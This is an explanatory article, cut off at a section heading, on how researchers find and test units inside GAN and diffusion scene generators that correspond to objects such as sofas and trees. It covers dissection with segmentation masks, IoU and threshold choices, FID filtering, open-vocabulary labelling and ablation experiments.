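# Which objects scene-generating image models represent internally, and how this depends on their training data

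## Scene generators and what it means for them to represent an object

A scene generator is a neural network that produces images of whole scenes, such as bedrooms, kitchens or churches, after training on photographs of such places. The photographs have no labels showing where objects such as stoves or trees are. Even so, researchers have found that parts of the activity inside some of these networks match kinds of object that people would name. They can measure which objects a network represents in this way and how far this depends on its training photographs.

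Most of the early measurements, from 2018 to 2020, concern generative adversarial networks, which diffusion models have since overtaken in image generation. The two designs make images differently, which affects what a researcher can look for inside them.

### Generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks that train together. The generator takes a list of random numbers, the latent vector $z$, and computes an image $G(z)$ from it. The discriminator takes either a training photograph or a generated image and estimates the probability that it is a photograph. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie et al., 2014) introduced the design and compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police.

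Training alternates between the two. In one step the discriminator's weights change so that its output moves towards 1 for photographs and towards 0 for generated images. In the next step the generator's weights change so that the discriminator's output for generated images rises. After training, researchers usually discard the discriminator and keep the generator. *Generative Models* (2026) explains the attraction of the arrangement: estimating the probability distribution of photographs directly is intractable, while separating two sets of images is an ordinary supervised task. In symbols, the two networks play the game

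$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

where $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of the training photographs and $p_z$ that of the random input. For a fixed generator, whose images have distribution $p_g$, the best possible discriminator outputs $p_{\text{data}}(x)/(p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x))$. Goodfellow and colleagues substituted this back into the formula and proved that the generator's optimum is $p_g = p_{\text{data}}$, at which point the discriminator outputs one half for every image.

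At that ideal end point, a generator would produce sofas exactly as often as they appear in the photographs. But the proof assumes unlimited capacity and a perfectly trained discriminator. In practice, GANs tend to capture only a subset of the variation in their training data, as Karras, Aila and colleagues noted in *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (2017). The formula also has no term for what happens between $z$ and $G(z)$, so two generators with identical output could compute it differently, one with a component for sofas and one without.

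### Layers, units and feature maps

The generator used most in this research is the Progressive GAN, which Karras and colleagues trained in stages. They started with 4×4-pixel images and repeatedly added layers to the generator and discriminator, doubling the resolution each time, so the networks learned large-scale structure before finer detail. They blended the new layers in gradually while the existing ones continued to train.

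Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, describe the version that produces scenes. It turns 512 random numbers into an image of 256×256 pixels through 15 convolutional layers:

| Layers | Grid of positions | Units per layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 4×4 | 512 |
| 3–4 | 8×8 | 512 |
| 5–6 | 16×16 | 512 |
| 7–8 | 32×32 | 256 |
| 9–10 | 64×64 | 128 |
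| 11–12 | 128×128 | 64 |
| 13–14 | 256×256 | 32 |
| 15 | 256×256 | 3 (red, green, blue) |

A unit is one channel of such a layer. It has a small block of weights, typically 3×3 positions deep enough to cover every unit of the layer before, and the network applies this same block at every position of the grid. The value of unit $u$ at position $p$ is

$$r_u(p) = \phi\Big(b_u + \sum_{v}\sum_{q} w_{u,v,q}\, r_v(p+q)\Big)$$

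where $v$ runs over the units of the previous layer, $q$ over the nine neighbouring positions, $w$ and $b$ are learned numbers, and $\phi$ leaves positive values alone and shrinks negative ones to a fifth. The grid of values that one unit produces for one image is its feature map. In layer 4 a feature map has 64 values, and each corresponds roughly to a square of 32×32 pixels in the finished image. It is therefore possible to enlarge the map, lay it over the image and see where the unit was active. Because the weights are the same everywhere, a unit that contributes to trees can do so on the left of one image and on the right of another.

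After each convolution, the Progressive GAN generator rescales the vector of unit values at each position to a fixed length. Each value therefore measures a unit's activity relative to that of the other units at the same position.

Bau and colleagues point out that a generator's unit for trees is active before the image exists, and that its activity is a step in the computation that draws the tree. The term "tree detector" therefore better fits a unit in a classifier, a network that receives an image and names what it shows.

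### Diffusion models

A diffusion model starts from noise and removes it in many small steps. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the version on which much later work builds. During training, the procedure takes a photograph $x_0$, draws random noise $\varepsilon$ of the same size, and mixes the two:

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\;\varepsilon$$

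The number $a_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number $t$ grows, so $x_t$ changes from an almost clean photograph to almost pure noise. The network receives $x_t$ and $t$ and outputs an estimate of $\varepsilon$. Training reduces the squared difference between this estimate and the true $\varepsilon$. To make a new image, the procedure starts with pure noise, then repeatedly runs the network and subtracts part of the estimated noise. The original procedure takes 1,000 steps and adds a little fresh noise along the way. *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2020) applies a different sampling rule to the same trained networks, including one that generates bedrooms and one that generates churches, and can produce images in 10 to 100 steps.

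The network in these models is a U-Net. Its convolutional layers first shrink the grid of positions and then enlarge it, and shortcut connections carry early feature maps directly to late layers. Its units have feature maps, as a GAN's do, but the network runs once per step, so each unit has a new feature map each time. A claim that a unit matches beds must therefore include the step.

### The photographs and the names of objects

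The training photographs for these generators come mainly from LSUN, which has a separate set of images for each scene category. Yu, Seff and colleagues (2015) collected candidate images from Google's image search. They combined the name of each type of place with 696 adjectives, such as "messy" and "sunny", and repeated the queries for every three-day period since 2009. Paid workers then answered one question about each image in a sample, such as whether it showed a kitchen. A classifier trained on their answers sorted the clear cases among the remaining images, and the process was repeated on the unclear ones.

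The labels therefore name only the type of place, not the objects in it. When a generator trains on one category, the label adds no information because every image has the same one, and *Cascaded Diffusion Models for High Fidelity Image Generation* (2021) accordingly treats the bedroom and church sets as two datasets without class labels. Some images are also mislabeled. Yu and colleagues estimate that around 90 percent of the labels are correct, but the check they describe covered 11 of LSUN's 20 object categories rather than its 10 scene categories, so the figure for kitchens or churches may differ. Search results for "messy kitchen" are also not a fair sample of the world's kitchens, and a generator can reflect only the photographs it trains on.

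The sets differ greatly in size. The dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, lists 3,033,042 training images for bedrooms, 2,212,277 for kitchens, 229,069 for conference rooms and 126,227 for outdoor churches. (In 2020 Bau and colleagues gave 1.26 million for churches, probably a misplaced decimal point, since *Swapping Autoencoder for Deep Image Manipulation* (2020) also reports 126,227.) LSUN is convenient for this subject because researchers can train the same architecture on each category and compare the results, but a bedroom generator and a church generator then differ in the amount of training data as well as its content.

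The names used for objects in a generator's images come from human labels in a separate dataset. For *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2016), one expert annotator outlined and named everything visible in about 25,000 images of scenes. The resulting dataset, ADE20K, has 2,693 classes of objects and "stuff", the paper's word for shapeless regions such as sky and grass. Researchers use it to train a segmentation model, a separate, supervised network that assigns an object class to every pixel of a new image. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) applied one with 336 object classes to the images its generators produced. Labels such as "sofa" and "tree" are therefore applied only after the generator has been trained, and the analysis cannot detect an object outside the segmentation model's vocabulary. The human labels are also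 somewhat inconsistent. When the ADE20K annotator labelled 61 images again after six months, 82.4 percent of the pixels received the same label as before. Some of the differences were in naming, such as "tree" for what had been a "palm tree".

ADE20K also shows why scenes suit the question better than most images do. Its average image contains 19.5 separate objects from 10.5 classes, compared with 1.7 classes per image in ImageNet, the standard collection for object recognition. In ADE20K, 150 classes account for 92.75 percent of all pixels, so nearly all of a scene can be divided into named things. A few classes appear very often and a great many appear rarely, which makes it possible to test whether a network's internal representation of objects follows their frequency.

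### Information that is present and information that is explicit

In one sense, a generator trivially represents any object it draws. Bau and colleagues set this sense aside at the start of their analysis. Let $r$ be all the feature maps that a chosen layer outputs. The layers up to that point compute $r = h(z)$ from the random input $z$, and the remaining layers compute the image $x = f(r)$. Since $f$ needs only $r$, anything visible in the image, such as a sofa, can be recovered from $r$ by running the remaining layers and looking at the result. By the same argument, the 512 random numbers in $z$ contain the sofa, and so do the pixels of the image. Information about the sofa can therefore be present in $r$ even if no particular part of $r$ stands for sofas.

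What varies is how the layer encodes the sofa. For Bau and colleagues an object class $c$ has an explicit representation if the layer's activity at the relevant positions $P$ splits into two parts,

$$r_P = (r_{U,P},\; r_{\overline{U},P})$$

where $U$ is some set of units and $\overline{U}$ all the others, such that the appearance of $c$ at those positions depends mainly on the units in $U$ and hardly at all on the rest. Suppose that 20 of the 512 units in layer 4 formed such a set for sofas. Changing those 20 would remove the sofa or put one in; changing the other 492 might repaint the wall and would leave the sofa standing. If no such set existed, every sofa would depend a little on everything, and the layer would contain the information without having any part that one could call its representation of a sofa.

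The words "mainly" and "hardly" make this a matter of degree, so any study has to choose a cut-off. The definition also requires that the sofa depend on the units, not just appear where they are active. A unit may be active wherever a sofa appears because it draws the shadow underneath. Dissection, which labels units by where they are active, therefore yields candidates, and only intervention can show that the sofa depends on them. Finally, the definition refers to sets of units, but a network might encode sofas in a particular mixture of all 512 activities. A unit-by-unit search could miss such a code even if it were just as orderly.

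Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) write on the web page for *GAN Dissection* that a computer could draw a scene by composing it from objects or by replaying an image it has memorised. We would expect a computer that composes scenes to have separable variables for objects.

Each layer of a Progressive GAN receives only the output of the layer before, so every layer's output must contain the information about objects that appear in the finished picture. This is not true of every layer in a diffusion model, because the skip connections in a U-Net let information bypass the middle of the network, and the partly denoised image carries information from one step to the next. A middle layer may therefore lack information about an object in the finished picture, so researchers have to measure whether that information is present at all.

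### Three rankings

One can compare what a network represents with its training data by ranking object classes in three ways. The data ranking orders classes by how common they are in the training photographs, the output ranking by how common they are in the generated images, and the internal ranking by how common they are among the network's internal features, for instance by how many units in a layer match each class.

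An invented example shows how these can come apart. Suppose a generator trains on photographs of churches, and someone counts three object classes:

| Object class | Photographs that contain it | Generated images that contain it | Units that match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | 70% | 75% | 8 |
| People | 50% | 5% | 0 |
| Doors | 40% | 45% | 12 |

The data ranking is trees, people, doors. People drop to last place in the output ranking because this generator has largely failed to learn them, which is known as mode dropping. The internal ranking, in the last column, puts doors first, possibly because a door has to match the wall around it in size, style and angle, so drawing it takes more separate variables than drawing foliage. The internal ranking therefore doesn't reliably show how common each object is in the photographs.

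The zero for people is ambiguous on its own. Here the generated images contain hardly any people, so there is little for a unit to match. If people had appeared in half of the generated images, the same zero would mean that the generator draws them without any single unit for them. The information would then be present but not explicit at the level of units. Telling these cases apart requires the output ranking as well as the other two.

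Prevalence can mean the number of photographs an object appears in or the share of pixels it covers. People might appear in half of the church photographs and cover 1 percent of the pixels, while doors appear in fewer photographs and cover 2 percent. People would then rank above doors by number of photographs but below them by area. A model's internal ranking can therefore match the training data on one measure but not the other.

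## Labelling internal units with object names

To rank the objects that a generator represents internally, a researcher first needs a name for each unit. Dissection compares where the unit is active in a generated image with where a segmentation model finds an object, such as a sofa, in the same image. If the two regions overlap well over many images, dissection labels the unit "sofa".

When the method began in 2017, it was used on image classifiers and relied on images in which people had marked the objects by hand. Bau, Zhu and colleagues explain on the web page for their 2020 paper, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Network*, that switching to a segmentation model made the method usable on generators.

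### From feature map to label

Bau and colleagues set out the procedure for generators in 2018. For a chosen layer it runs as follows:

1. Generate a sample of images from random inputs, and store the layer's feature maps for each one. The published scores come from samples of 1,000 images.
2. Run the segmentation model on every image. For each object class this gives a mask, a grid with ones at the pixels of that class and zeros elsewhere.
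3. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the image.
4. Choose a threshold, and mark every pixel where the enlarged map exceeds it. The unit now has a mask too.
5. Measure the overlap between the unit's mask and the mask of each class, over all images together.
6. Label the unit with the class that overlaps most.

The segmentation model recognises whole objects, 29 parts of large objects and 25 materials. Bau and colleagues added the top, bottom, left and right halves of every object as separate classes, so that a unit active only on the lower half of cabinets could be matched to a class.

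The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area that both masks cover divided by the area that at least one of them covers:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_z\,\big|(r_u^{\uparrow} > t_{u,c}) \wedge s_c(x)\big|}{\mathbb{E}_z\,\big|(r_u^{\uparrow} > t_{u,c}) \vee s_c(x)\big|}$$

Here $r_u^{\uparrow}$ is the enlarged feature map of unit $u$, $t_{u,c}$ is the threshold, and $s_c(x)$ is the mask of class $c$ in the generated image $x = G(z)$. Vertical bars denote the number of pixels. IoU is 0 if the masks share no pixels and 1 if they are identical.

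The formula averages the intersection and union areas over all images before dividing. An image with no sofa and no activity in the unit therefore doesn't affect the score, while an image in which the unit is active on a bare wall enlarges the union and lowers the score. If IoU were instead calculated for each image and then averaged, a tiny sofa in the background would count as much as one that fills the room, and images where both masks are empty would have no score.

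The result depends on the threshold, since a low one marks most of the image and a high one marks only a few pixels. For each pair of unit and class, Bau and colleagues choose the threshold with the highest information quality ratio:

$$t_{u,c} = \arg\max_t \frac{I(M_t;\, s_c)}{H(M_t,\, s_c)}$$

$M_t$ is the unit's mask at threshold $t$. The mutual information $I$ measures how much knowing whether the unit marks a pixel helps in guessing whether that pixel belongs to a sofa. The joint entropy $H$ measures the total uncertainty about both facts. The ratio $I/H$ is 0 if the two masks are statistically independent and 1 if each determines the other. Bau and colleagues set the threshold on a separate set of images, so the IoU is not inflated by fitting the threshold to the same pixels.

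An invented case shows the arithmetic. Take 100,000 pixels, of which 20,000 belong to sofas. At some threshold the unit marks 15,000 pixels, and 8,000 of those are sofa:

| | Sofa | Not sofa | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit marks the pixel | 8,000 | 7,000 | 15,000 |
| Unit does not mark it | 12,000 | 73,000 | 85,000 |
| Total | 20,000 | 80,000 | 100,000 |

The union is 8,000 + 7,000 + 12,000 = 27,000 pixels, so the IoU is 8,000/27,000, or about 0.30. Dividing the four inner cells by 100,000 gives the probabilities 0.08, 0.07, 0.12 and 0.73, whose joint entropy is about 1.26 bits. The entropy of "sofa or not" alone is 0.72 bits, and that of "marked or not" is 0.61 bits. The mutual information is the sum of these two entropies minus the joint entropy, or about 0.07 bits. Dividing it by the joint entropy gives the ratio, about 0.06.

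Raising the threshold until the unit marks only 6,000 pixels, 5,000 of them sofa, increases the ratio to about 0.09, so the procedure ranks this threshold above the first. But the IoU falls to 5,000/21,000, or 0.24, because the smaller mask misses more of the sofas. The IoU reported by dissection is therefore not always the unit's highest possible IoU.

A mask of 15,000 pixels placed with no regard to sofas would still hit about 3,000 sofa pixels by chance, giving an IoU of about 0.09. This is above the 0.05 cut-off that Bau and colleagues use to count a unit as matching a class, but they also require the two masks to agree on more than 75 percent of all pixels. The randomly placed mask agrees with the sofas on about 71 percent and fails, while the unit in the table agrees on 81 percent and passes. For small objects, an IoU of 0.05 is already far above chance, and this difference between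 large and small objects matters when researchers compare classes.

Real units score in the same range as the invented one. In a generator trained on dining rooms, one unit of layer 3 matches tables with an IoU of 0.34. If the two masks were the same size, each would share about half of its pixels with the other. The tables differ in colour, material, shape, viewpoint and the amount of clutter on them, so the unit does not simply follow one pattern of pixels. In a living-room generator, a unit of layer 4 matches sofas with an IoU of 0.29. The dining-room layer has 31 units, out of 512, that match tables or parts of tables, and the living-room layer has 65 that match sofas.

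Scores of about 0.3 partly reflect two limits that lower a unit's IoU however well it follows its object. Feature maps in layers 3 and 4 have only 8×8 positions, too few to trace the leg of a table. The segmentation model also makes errors. Bau and colleagues report in the 2020 paper that it reached a mean IoU of 23.4 percent on objects, 28.8 percent on parts and 54.2 percent on materials. Such a mean normally gives every class equal weight, so many rare classes pull it down, and the model is probably much better on sofas and tables. Still, a sofa unit's IoU measures its agreement with the pixels the model labels as sofa, including any it labels wrongly.

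The 2020 paper also simplified the threshold. For every class, each unit's mask covers the top 1 percent of its activations over all positions and images, and the unit gets a label if its best IoU exceeds 4 percent. This removes the search for a threshold but limits the IoU of large classes. A mask that covers 1 percent of all pixels cannot reach an IoU of 4 percent with a class that covers more than a quarter of them, even if the whole mask lies inside the class. IoU values and unit counts from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable.

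### Which layers match objects

The same procedure gives very different results in different layers. In the first convolutional layer of the living-room generator, Bau and colleagues found two units that tended to match the ceiling and no others that matched an object class well. They call this layer entangled. Many units in layers 4 to 7 match objects and parts of objects, with the greatest variety of objects in layers 4 to 6. From layer 10 on, units match materials, edges and colours.

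The coarse grid may partly explain the first layer's poor result. Each of its 4×4 positions covers a square of 64×64 pixels in the finished image, so even a unit that responded only to lamps would overlap poorly with them. However, the first layer does not match sofas either, although a sofa can fill several of these squares. A finer grid also does not guarantee a match, because the late layers have the finest grids and the fewest objects.

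Classifiers show the opposite order, with objects most explicit in the late layers. In VGG-16, a network that sorts photographs into 365 types of place, Bau and colleagues found that the last convolutional layer matched 51 object classes, more than any other layer, along with 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. The network uses that layer's output to decide the type of place, and objects are good evidence for that decision. A generator's last layers have to produce pixels, so it makes sense that objects are explicit in earlier layers.

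For a generator trained on kitchens, the same paper found the greatest variety of objects and parts in layer 5. It reports 19 object-specific units there, 41 units for parts, one for a material and six for colours. These numbers may count distinct classes instead of units, as the figures for the classifier do. If so, the layer has more than 67 labelled units, since the paper reports that classes such as "oven" and "chair" each match many units.

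The reason parts outnumber whole objects among the generator's labels is also uncertain. The generator may build objects such as ovens from separately controlled pieces. But the vocabulary contained 1,452 parts and only 335 object classes, so each unit had over four times as many chances to match a part, and the 1 percent threshold favours small regions. In the classifier, whole objects outnumbered parts under the same vocabulary and threshold, which is some evidence that the generator does build objects from pieces.

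Comparing generators on a single layer may miss objects that are explicit in another layer. Bau and colleagues used layer 4 for most of their comparisons in 2018. They also applied dissection to that layer of a bedroom generator at several points during its training. The number of matching units, the number of object classes they covered and the average IoU all rose during training, which indicates that the matches come from what the network learns and not from its architecture alone.

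### How the labels compare with people's

To check the labels, Bau and colleagues asked paid workers to name the units of layer 4 in the living-room generator. The workers saw the images that activated each unit most strongly, with the active patches highlighted, and described the patches in one or two words. They gave five to nine answers per unit, 3,728 in all. For 201 units, at least half of the answers were the same word, for example "sofa", "fireplace" or "wicker". In a second round, workers judged whether the labels were accurate.

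| Group of units | Number |
|---|---|
| All units in the layer | 512 |
| People agree on a word | 201 |
| People agree, and dissection finds a label with IoU above 0.05 | 154 |
| Both give the same word | 104 |
| Most raters accept the label from dissection | 149 |

Most of the 50 labels that differed from the human word were close in meaning. Dissection gave "ottoman" where people had written "sofa", "curtain" for "window" and "painting" for "picture". Raters accepted nearly all of these, so 149 of the 154 labels passed. The differences still matter when ranking object classes, because a unit labelled "curtain" adds to the count for curtains, not windows. The 104 exact matches are the more cautious figure for that purpose, although people also vary in which of these words they choose.

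The check began with the units on which people agreed, so it doesn't measure the accuracy of any labels that dissection gave the other 311, where mistakes may well be more common. *D-Scope* (2026), a study of diffusion transformers, which use a transformer in place of a U-Net, addresses a similar problem by reporting two numbers. Coherence measures how consistent the visual evidence for a feature is, and coverage measures how many features have enough evidence to judge. A method that names only the easiest features would score high on coherence but low on coverage.

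In all five cases where raters rejected a label, people and the algorithm had looked at different samples. For example, dissection labeled one unit "ceiling", while people labeled it "sofa". The active patches lay mostly on sofas in the 20 images that activated the unit most, but mostly on ceilings across the full 1,000 images. Neither label is simply wrong, because "sofa" describes the unit's peak activity and "ceiling" describes its more ordinary activity. A procedure that allows only one threshold and one label per unit has to omit one of them.

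People described another 47 units with a word, but dissection gave no confident label for them. Some of these units matched things for which the segmentation model had no class. One unit was consistently active on white letterbox bars, the blank strips at the top and bottom of some images. Omitting these bars from a ranking of objects does less harm than omitting a real object, because they are part of the image file, not the room.

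A correct label also doesn't show how much the unit contributes to the object's appearance in images. In the kitchen generator, Bau and colleagues tested a unit that dissection had matched to parts of windows. They took 800 generated images with a window covering more than 5 percent of the picture and 800 without one, and classified them by applying a simple cut-off to the unit's peak activation. This was right for 78.2 percent of the images, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The errors included kitchens with large windows in which the unit was inactive. Other units can evidently produce windows too, and identifying them requires intervening on the units.

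### Images that mislead the segmentation model

Dissection assumes that the segmentation model can label generated images accurately. That model was trained on photographs, and its masks become unreliable when an image looks little like one. Bau and colleagues encountered this problem with a WGAN-GP, an earlier type of GAN, which they tested on bedrooms. Many of its images were badly distorted, and the segmentation model labelled parts of them as sky, ground and buildings. Dissection then assigned these outdoor labels to units in the bedroom generator.

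Their remedy was to leave out the units that go with unrealistic images. The measure of realism is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two sets of images. An image classifier called Inception turns every image into a list of numbers, and each set then has a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The distance is

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

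and a lower value means that the sets are more alike. To give a single unit an FID, Bau and colleagues generated 200,000 images, kept the 10,000 that activated the unit most, and compared these with 50,000 photographs. For the WGAN-GP they then ignored every unit with an FID of 55 or more. The spurious labels "sky", "ground" and "building" disappeared from the results.

A unit's FID is an imperfect guide to whether it produces bad images. In a different model, a Progressive GAN, people had flagged 20 units of layer 4 for producing visible faults, and only 10 of these were among the 20 units with the highest FID.

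The filter is also less reliable for rare objects. Bau and colleagues point out that the 10,000 images that activate a unit most are a skewed selection. Suppose a unit represented cots, and cots were rare in the training photographs. Its selection would consist of nurseries, which differ from the average bedroom photograph even if every image looks perfectly real. That difference raises the FID, so a strict cut-off could delete a correct label. Bau and colleagues also write that the right threshold depends on the distribution of images, so 55 is not a general standard.

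### Open vocabularies and written descriptions

Segmentation models of 2025 and 2026 no longer need a fixed list of classes. An open-vocabulary model takes an image and words, and marks the pixels that match the words. *SAM 3* (2025), from Meta Superintelligence Labs, describes a model that accepts any short noun phrase, such as "yellow school bus", and outlines every matching object. Meta reports that it is twice as accurate as existing systems at this task. The system that generated the model's training data produced four million distinct concept labels. A separate component of the model predicts whether the named object is in the image.

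La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, rebuilt dissection around such models. The user lists concepts, an open-vocabulary model called CAT-Seg produces their masks, and a search finds the combination of up to three concepts that best overlaps the unit's activations, such as "cat AND white". They tested this on classifiers, not generators. One test used the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier and photographs from ADE20K, which has human outlines for comparison. For the units' highest activations, the average IoU was 0.079 with the open-vocabulary masks, 0.070 with the human outlines and 0.065 with a conventional segmentation model. For the lowest activations, all three averages were between 0.21 and 0.22. In a study, 100 participants rated how well the labels fitted the active regions. Labels from the open-vocabulary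 masks and from the human outlines both scored 3.53 out of 5, and those from the conventional model scored 3.10.

The new masks overlap with units about as well as the old ones, but they do not always lead to the same names. For the highest activations, only 56 percent of the concepts in the labels agreed with those from the human outlines. Some of the differences were errors, such as labelling vertical tanks as arcade machines. More often, the two methods used different words for much the same thing. One unit was labelled "CD player" using the human outlines and "video player" using CAT-Seg. A longer list of words makes this worse. If it contains both "cushion" and "pillow", units for one kind of object will be split between two labels, and the object will look less well represented than it is. Comparing two generators therefore requires using the same list for both and merging such pairs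 beforehand.

An open vocabulary does let users add missing words. La Rosa and Gilpin found a unit that seemed to respond to shops and shop windows, for which ADE20K has no label. The search had labelled it "trade name", with an IoU of 0.093. After they added the missing concepts and generated the masks again, the search selected the new words and the IoU rose. Adding a wrong word does little harm, because the search drops any concept that fits the unit less well. The white letterbox bars might still be a problem. La Rosa and Gilpin found units that respond to visual patterns, and they write that segmentation models need further work before they can mark such patterns on request.

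Their version also sorts a unit's activations into five ranges and labels each range separately, a technique that *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) traces to an earlier method called Clustered Compositional Explanations. The living-room unit that was "sofa" at its peak activation and "ceiling" elsewhere could then carry both labels. Because a unit may have five labels, anyone counting units per object has to specify which range they are using.

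Other tools don't use masks and have a language model write the description. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) labels one unit at a time in a loop. A language model proposes a new concept based on the concepts tried so far and their scores. An image generator makes five pictures of it, the network under study processes them, and the unit's average activation becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a more general concept based on the three best. In one case, the loop went from "pool table" to "weightlifting", which activated the unit more strongly. On average, 25 percent of the concepts *LINE* found were missing from predefined vocabularies.

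To test a description, Zaigrajew and colleagues generated new images from it and measured how often they activated the unit more than control images did. For LINE's descriptions, this happened 93 and 94 percent of the time on two classifiers trained on photographs of scenes, compared with 89 percent for CLIP-Dissect, an older method that picks words from a given list. But this test suits LINE especially well, because LINE's loop also searches for words whose generated images activate the unit. A second test correlated the unit's activation with how well each image fitted the description. On both scene classifiers, another method, Describe-and-Dissect, did better than LINE on this test, and every method's average correlation was below 0.1.

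LINE cannot label the units of a GAN generator, because it needs to feed images into the network and a GAN generator takes only random numbers. A diffusion model takes a noisy image as input, so adapting LINE to diffusion models seems possible. The adapted version would still reduce each feature map to one number per image, which cannot show whether the unit was active on a sofa or on the wall behind it.

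Most work on diffusion models still uses masks to label units. In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) labelled features of Stable Diffusion v1.4, a model that makes images from written prompts. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. They generated images from 40,000 prompts, then used three existing models in turn to list the objects in each image, draw boxes around them and trace their outlines. They gave a feature an object's name if the IoU between the feature's active region and the object's mask was above 0.5, and a feature could have several names. They appear to apply this threshold to one mask at a time, so it is not directly comparable with the 0.05 threshold that Bau and colleagues applied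 to whole samples.

Tinaz and colleagues decided against using descriptions from a language model because, in their view, these carry over the model's errors, such as naming objects that are not in the picture, and depend on the wording of the instructions. Such descriptions are also so resource-intensive that earlier work had based each one on a few dozen images. Masks also have limits. When Tinaz and colleagues used the features to predict where objects would appear in the final image, the predictions were often more accurate than the masks used to score them, so the reported IoU understates how well the features locate objects.

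Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, starts with an object's name and looks for matching features. He generates pictures of the object with SDXL-Turbo, a diffusion model that needs only one step, and uses SAM 3 to mask the object by name. He shrinks the mask to fit the feature map, whereas dissection enlarges the feature map to fit the image. A position counts as part of the object if more than half of its pixels are in the mask. He then ranks the features by how much larger their share of the total activation is on this object than on other objects. This guarantees a result for every object on the list, including a rare one that might never be any unit's best match, but it cannot discover objects that are not on the list.

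The difficulty that the WGAN-GP exposed remains, because all of these masks still depend on a model recognising what a generator drew. If SAM 3 returns no mask for an image, Baker's procedure treats every position in it as an example of the object's absence, even if the object is there in a form that SAM 3 did not recognise. Current generators distort their images far less than a WGAN-GP did, but recognition can still fail on them. Baker had to use SDXL-Turbo images to retrain his evaluation classifiers, because the published versions had trouble distinguishing the styles of those images.

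## Testing whether the labelled units produce the objects

A unit can match an object without helping to produce it. For example, a unit that matches sofas may produce only the shadow under them. The network computes every unit of a layer from the same previous layer, so the sofa and shadow units may be active together because they share an input. Later layers may also give a unit so little weight that its activity hardly affects the picture. To find out which units help produce an object, Bau and colleagues changed the activity of chosen units, left the rest of the network alone and checked whether the object appeared in the new image.

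### Forcing units off and on

Let $U$ be a set of units in one layer and $P$ a set of positions on that layer's grid, and let $f$ again stand for the remaining layers, which turn feature maps into an image. Ablation sets the units in $U$ to zero at $P$. Insertion sets them to a value $k$ that is typical of the object:

$$x_a = f(0,\; r_{\overline{U,P}}) \qquad\qquad x_i = f(k,\; r_{\overline{U,P}})$$

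Here $r_{\overline{U,P}}$ is all the other activity in the layer, which keeps its original values. The constant $k$ has one entry per unit and differs between object classes. For doors, each entry is the unit's mean activity at positions where the generated image shows a door. The mean gives more weight to positions that the door fills than to positions it only touches.

The average causal effect (ACE) is the difference that the units make to the object's pixels:

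$$\delta_{U \to c} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_i)] - \mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_a)]}{\mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x)]}$$

As in dissection, $s_c$ is the segmentation model's mask for class $c$. The denominator is the share of pixels that the class covers in unaltered images. Without it, rare classes could never score highly, as these invented figures show:

| Share of pixels | Trees | Doors |
|---|---|---|
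| Unaltered images | 20% | 1% |
| After insertion | 32% | 5% |
| After ablation | 8% | 0.2% |
| Insertion minus ablation | 24 points | 4.8 points |
| ACE after normalisation | 1.2 | 4.8 |

The normalisation also biases the score towards classes that start with few pixels. Ablation adds at most 1 to any class's score, because a class cannot lose more than all of its pixels. Insertion can add up to 99 for a class that starts with 1 percent of the pixels, but only up to 4 for one that starts with 20 percent. When Bau and colleagues compared classes in conference rooms, they reported only the share of an object's pixels that ablation removed, which avoids this bias.

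### Searching for a small causal set

Objects tend to depend on more than one unit, so the test needs a set. A layer of 512 units has about $4 \times 10^{35}$ different sets of 20, far too many to try. Bau and colleagues therefore gave every unit a weight $\alpha_u$ between 0 and 1 and intervened on all units at once, each in proportion to its weight:

$$x'_a = f\big((1-\alpha)\odot r_P,\; r_{\overline{P}}\big) \qquad x'_i = f\big(\alpha \odot k + (1-\alpha)\odot r_P,\; r_{\overline{P}}\big)$$

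The symbol $\odot$ means that each unit's feature map is multiplied by that unit's own number. With a weight of 0.3, ablation takes away 30 percent of a unit's activity, and insertion moves it 30 percent of the way to $k$. The weights can now change gradually, and stochastic gradient descent looks for those that minimise

$$-\delta_{\alpha \to c} + \lambda \lVert \alpha \rVert_2$$

The first term rewards a large causal effect. The second is an L2 penalty on the weights, so a unit keeps a high weight only if it contributes enough to the effect. The penalty pushes a weight down less as the weight nears zero, so many units are likely to end with small nonzero weights. Bau and colleagues then keep the $n$ largest weights and set the others to zero.

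The search starts from the dissection results. Each unit's initial weight is its IoU with the class divided by the highest IoU of any unit, so the best-matching unit starts at 1. This is a sensible starting point, though it may favour units already labelled with the class.

For rare classes, most positions are uninformative for the search because no combination of units will produce the object there, such as a door in the sky. Bau and colleagues therefore chose training positions so that half already show the object and the other half do not, but would if all 512 units were set to $k$. For the final measurement, they ablated units over the whole image and inserted them at single positions drawn uniformly at random.

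They set $n$ to 20, about 4 percent of the layer's units, to compare classes and generators on an equal basis. Removing more units removes more of an object, so comparing the effect of removing 10 window units with that of removing 50 chair units would reveal little about windows and chairs. The number 20 is a convention, and it stays the same whether an object depends on 10 units or 60.

### Removing trees, people and furniture

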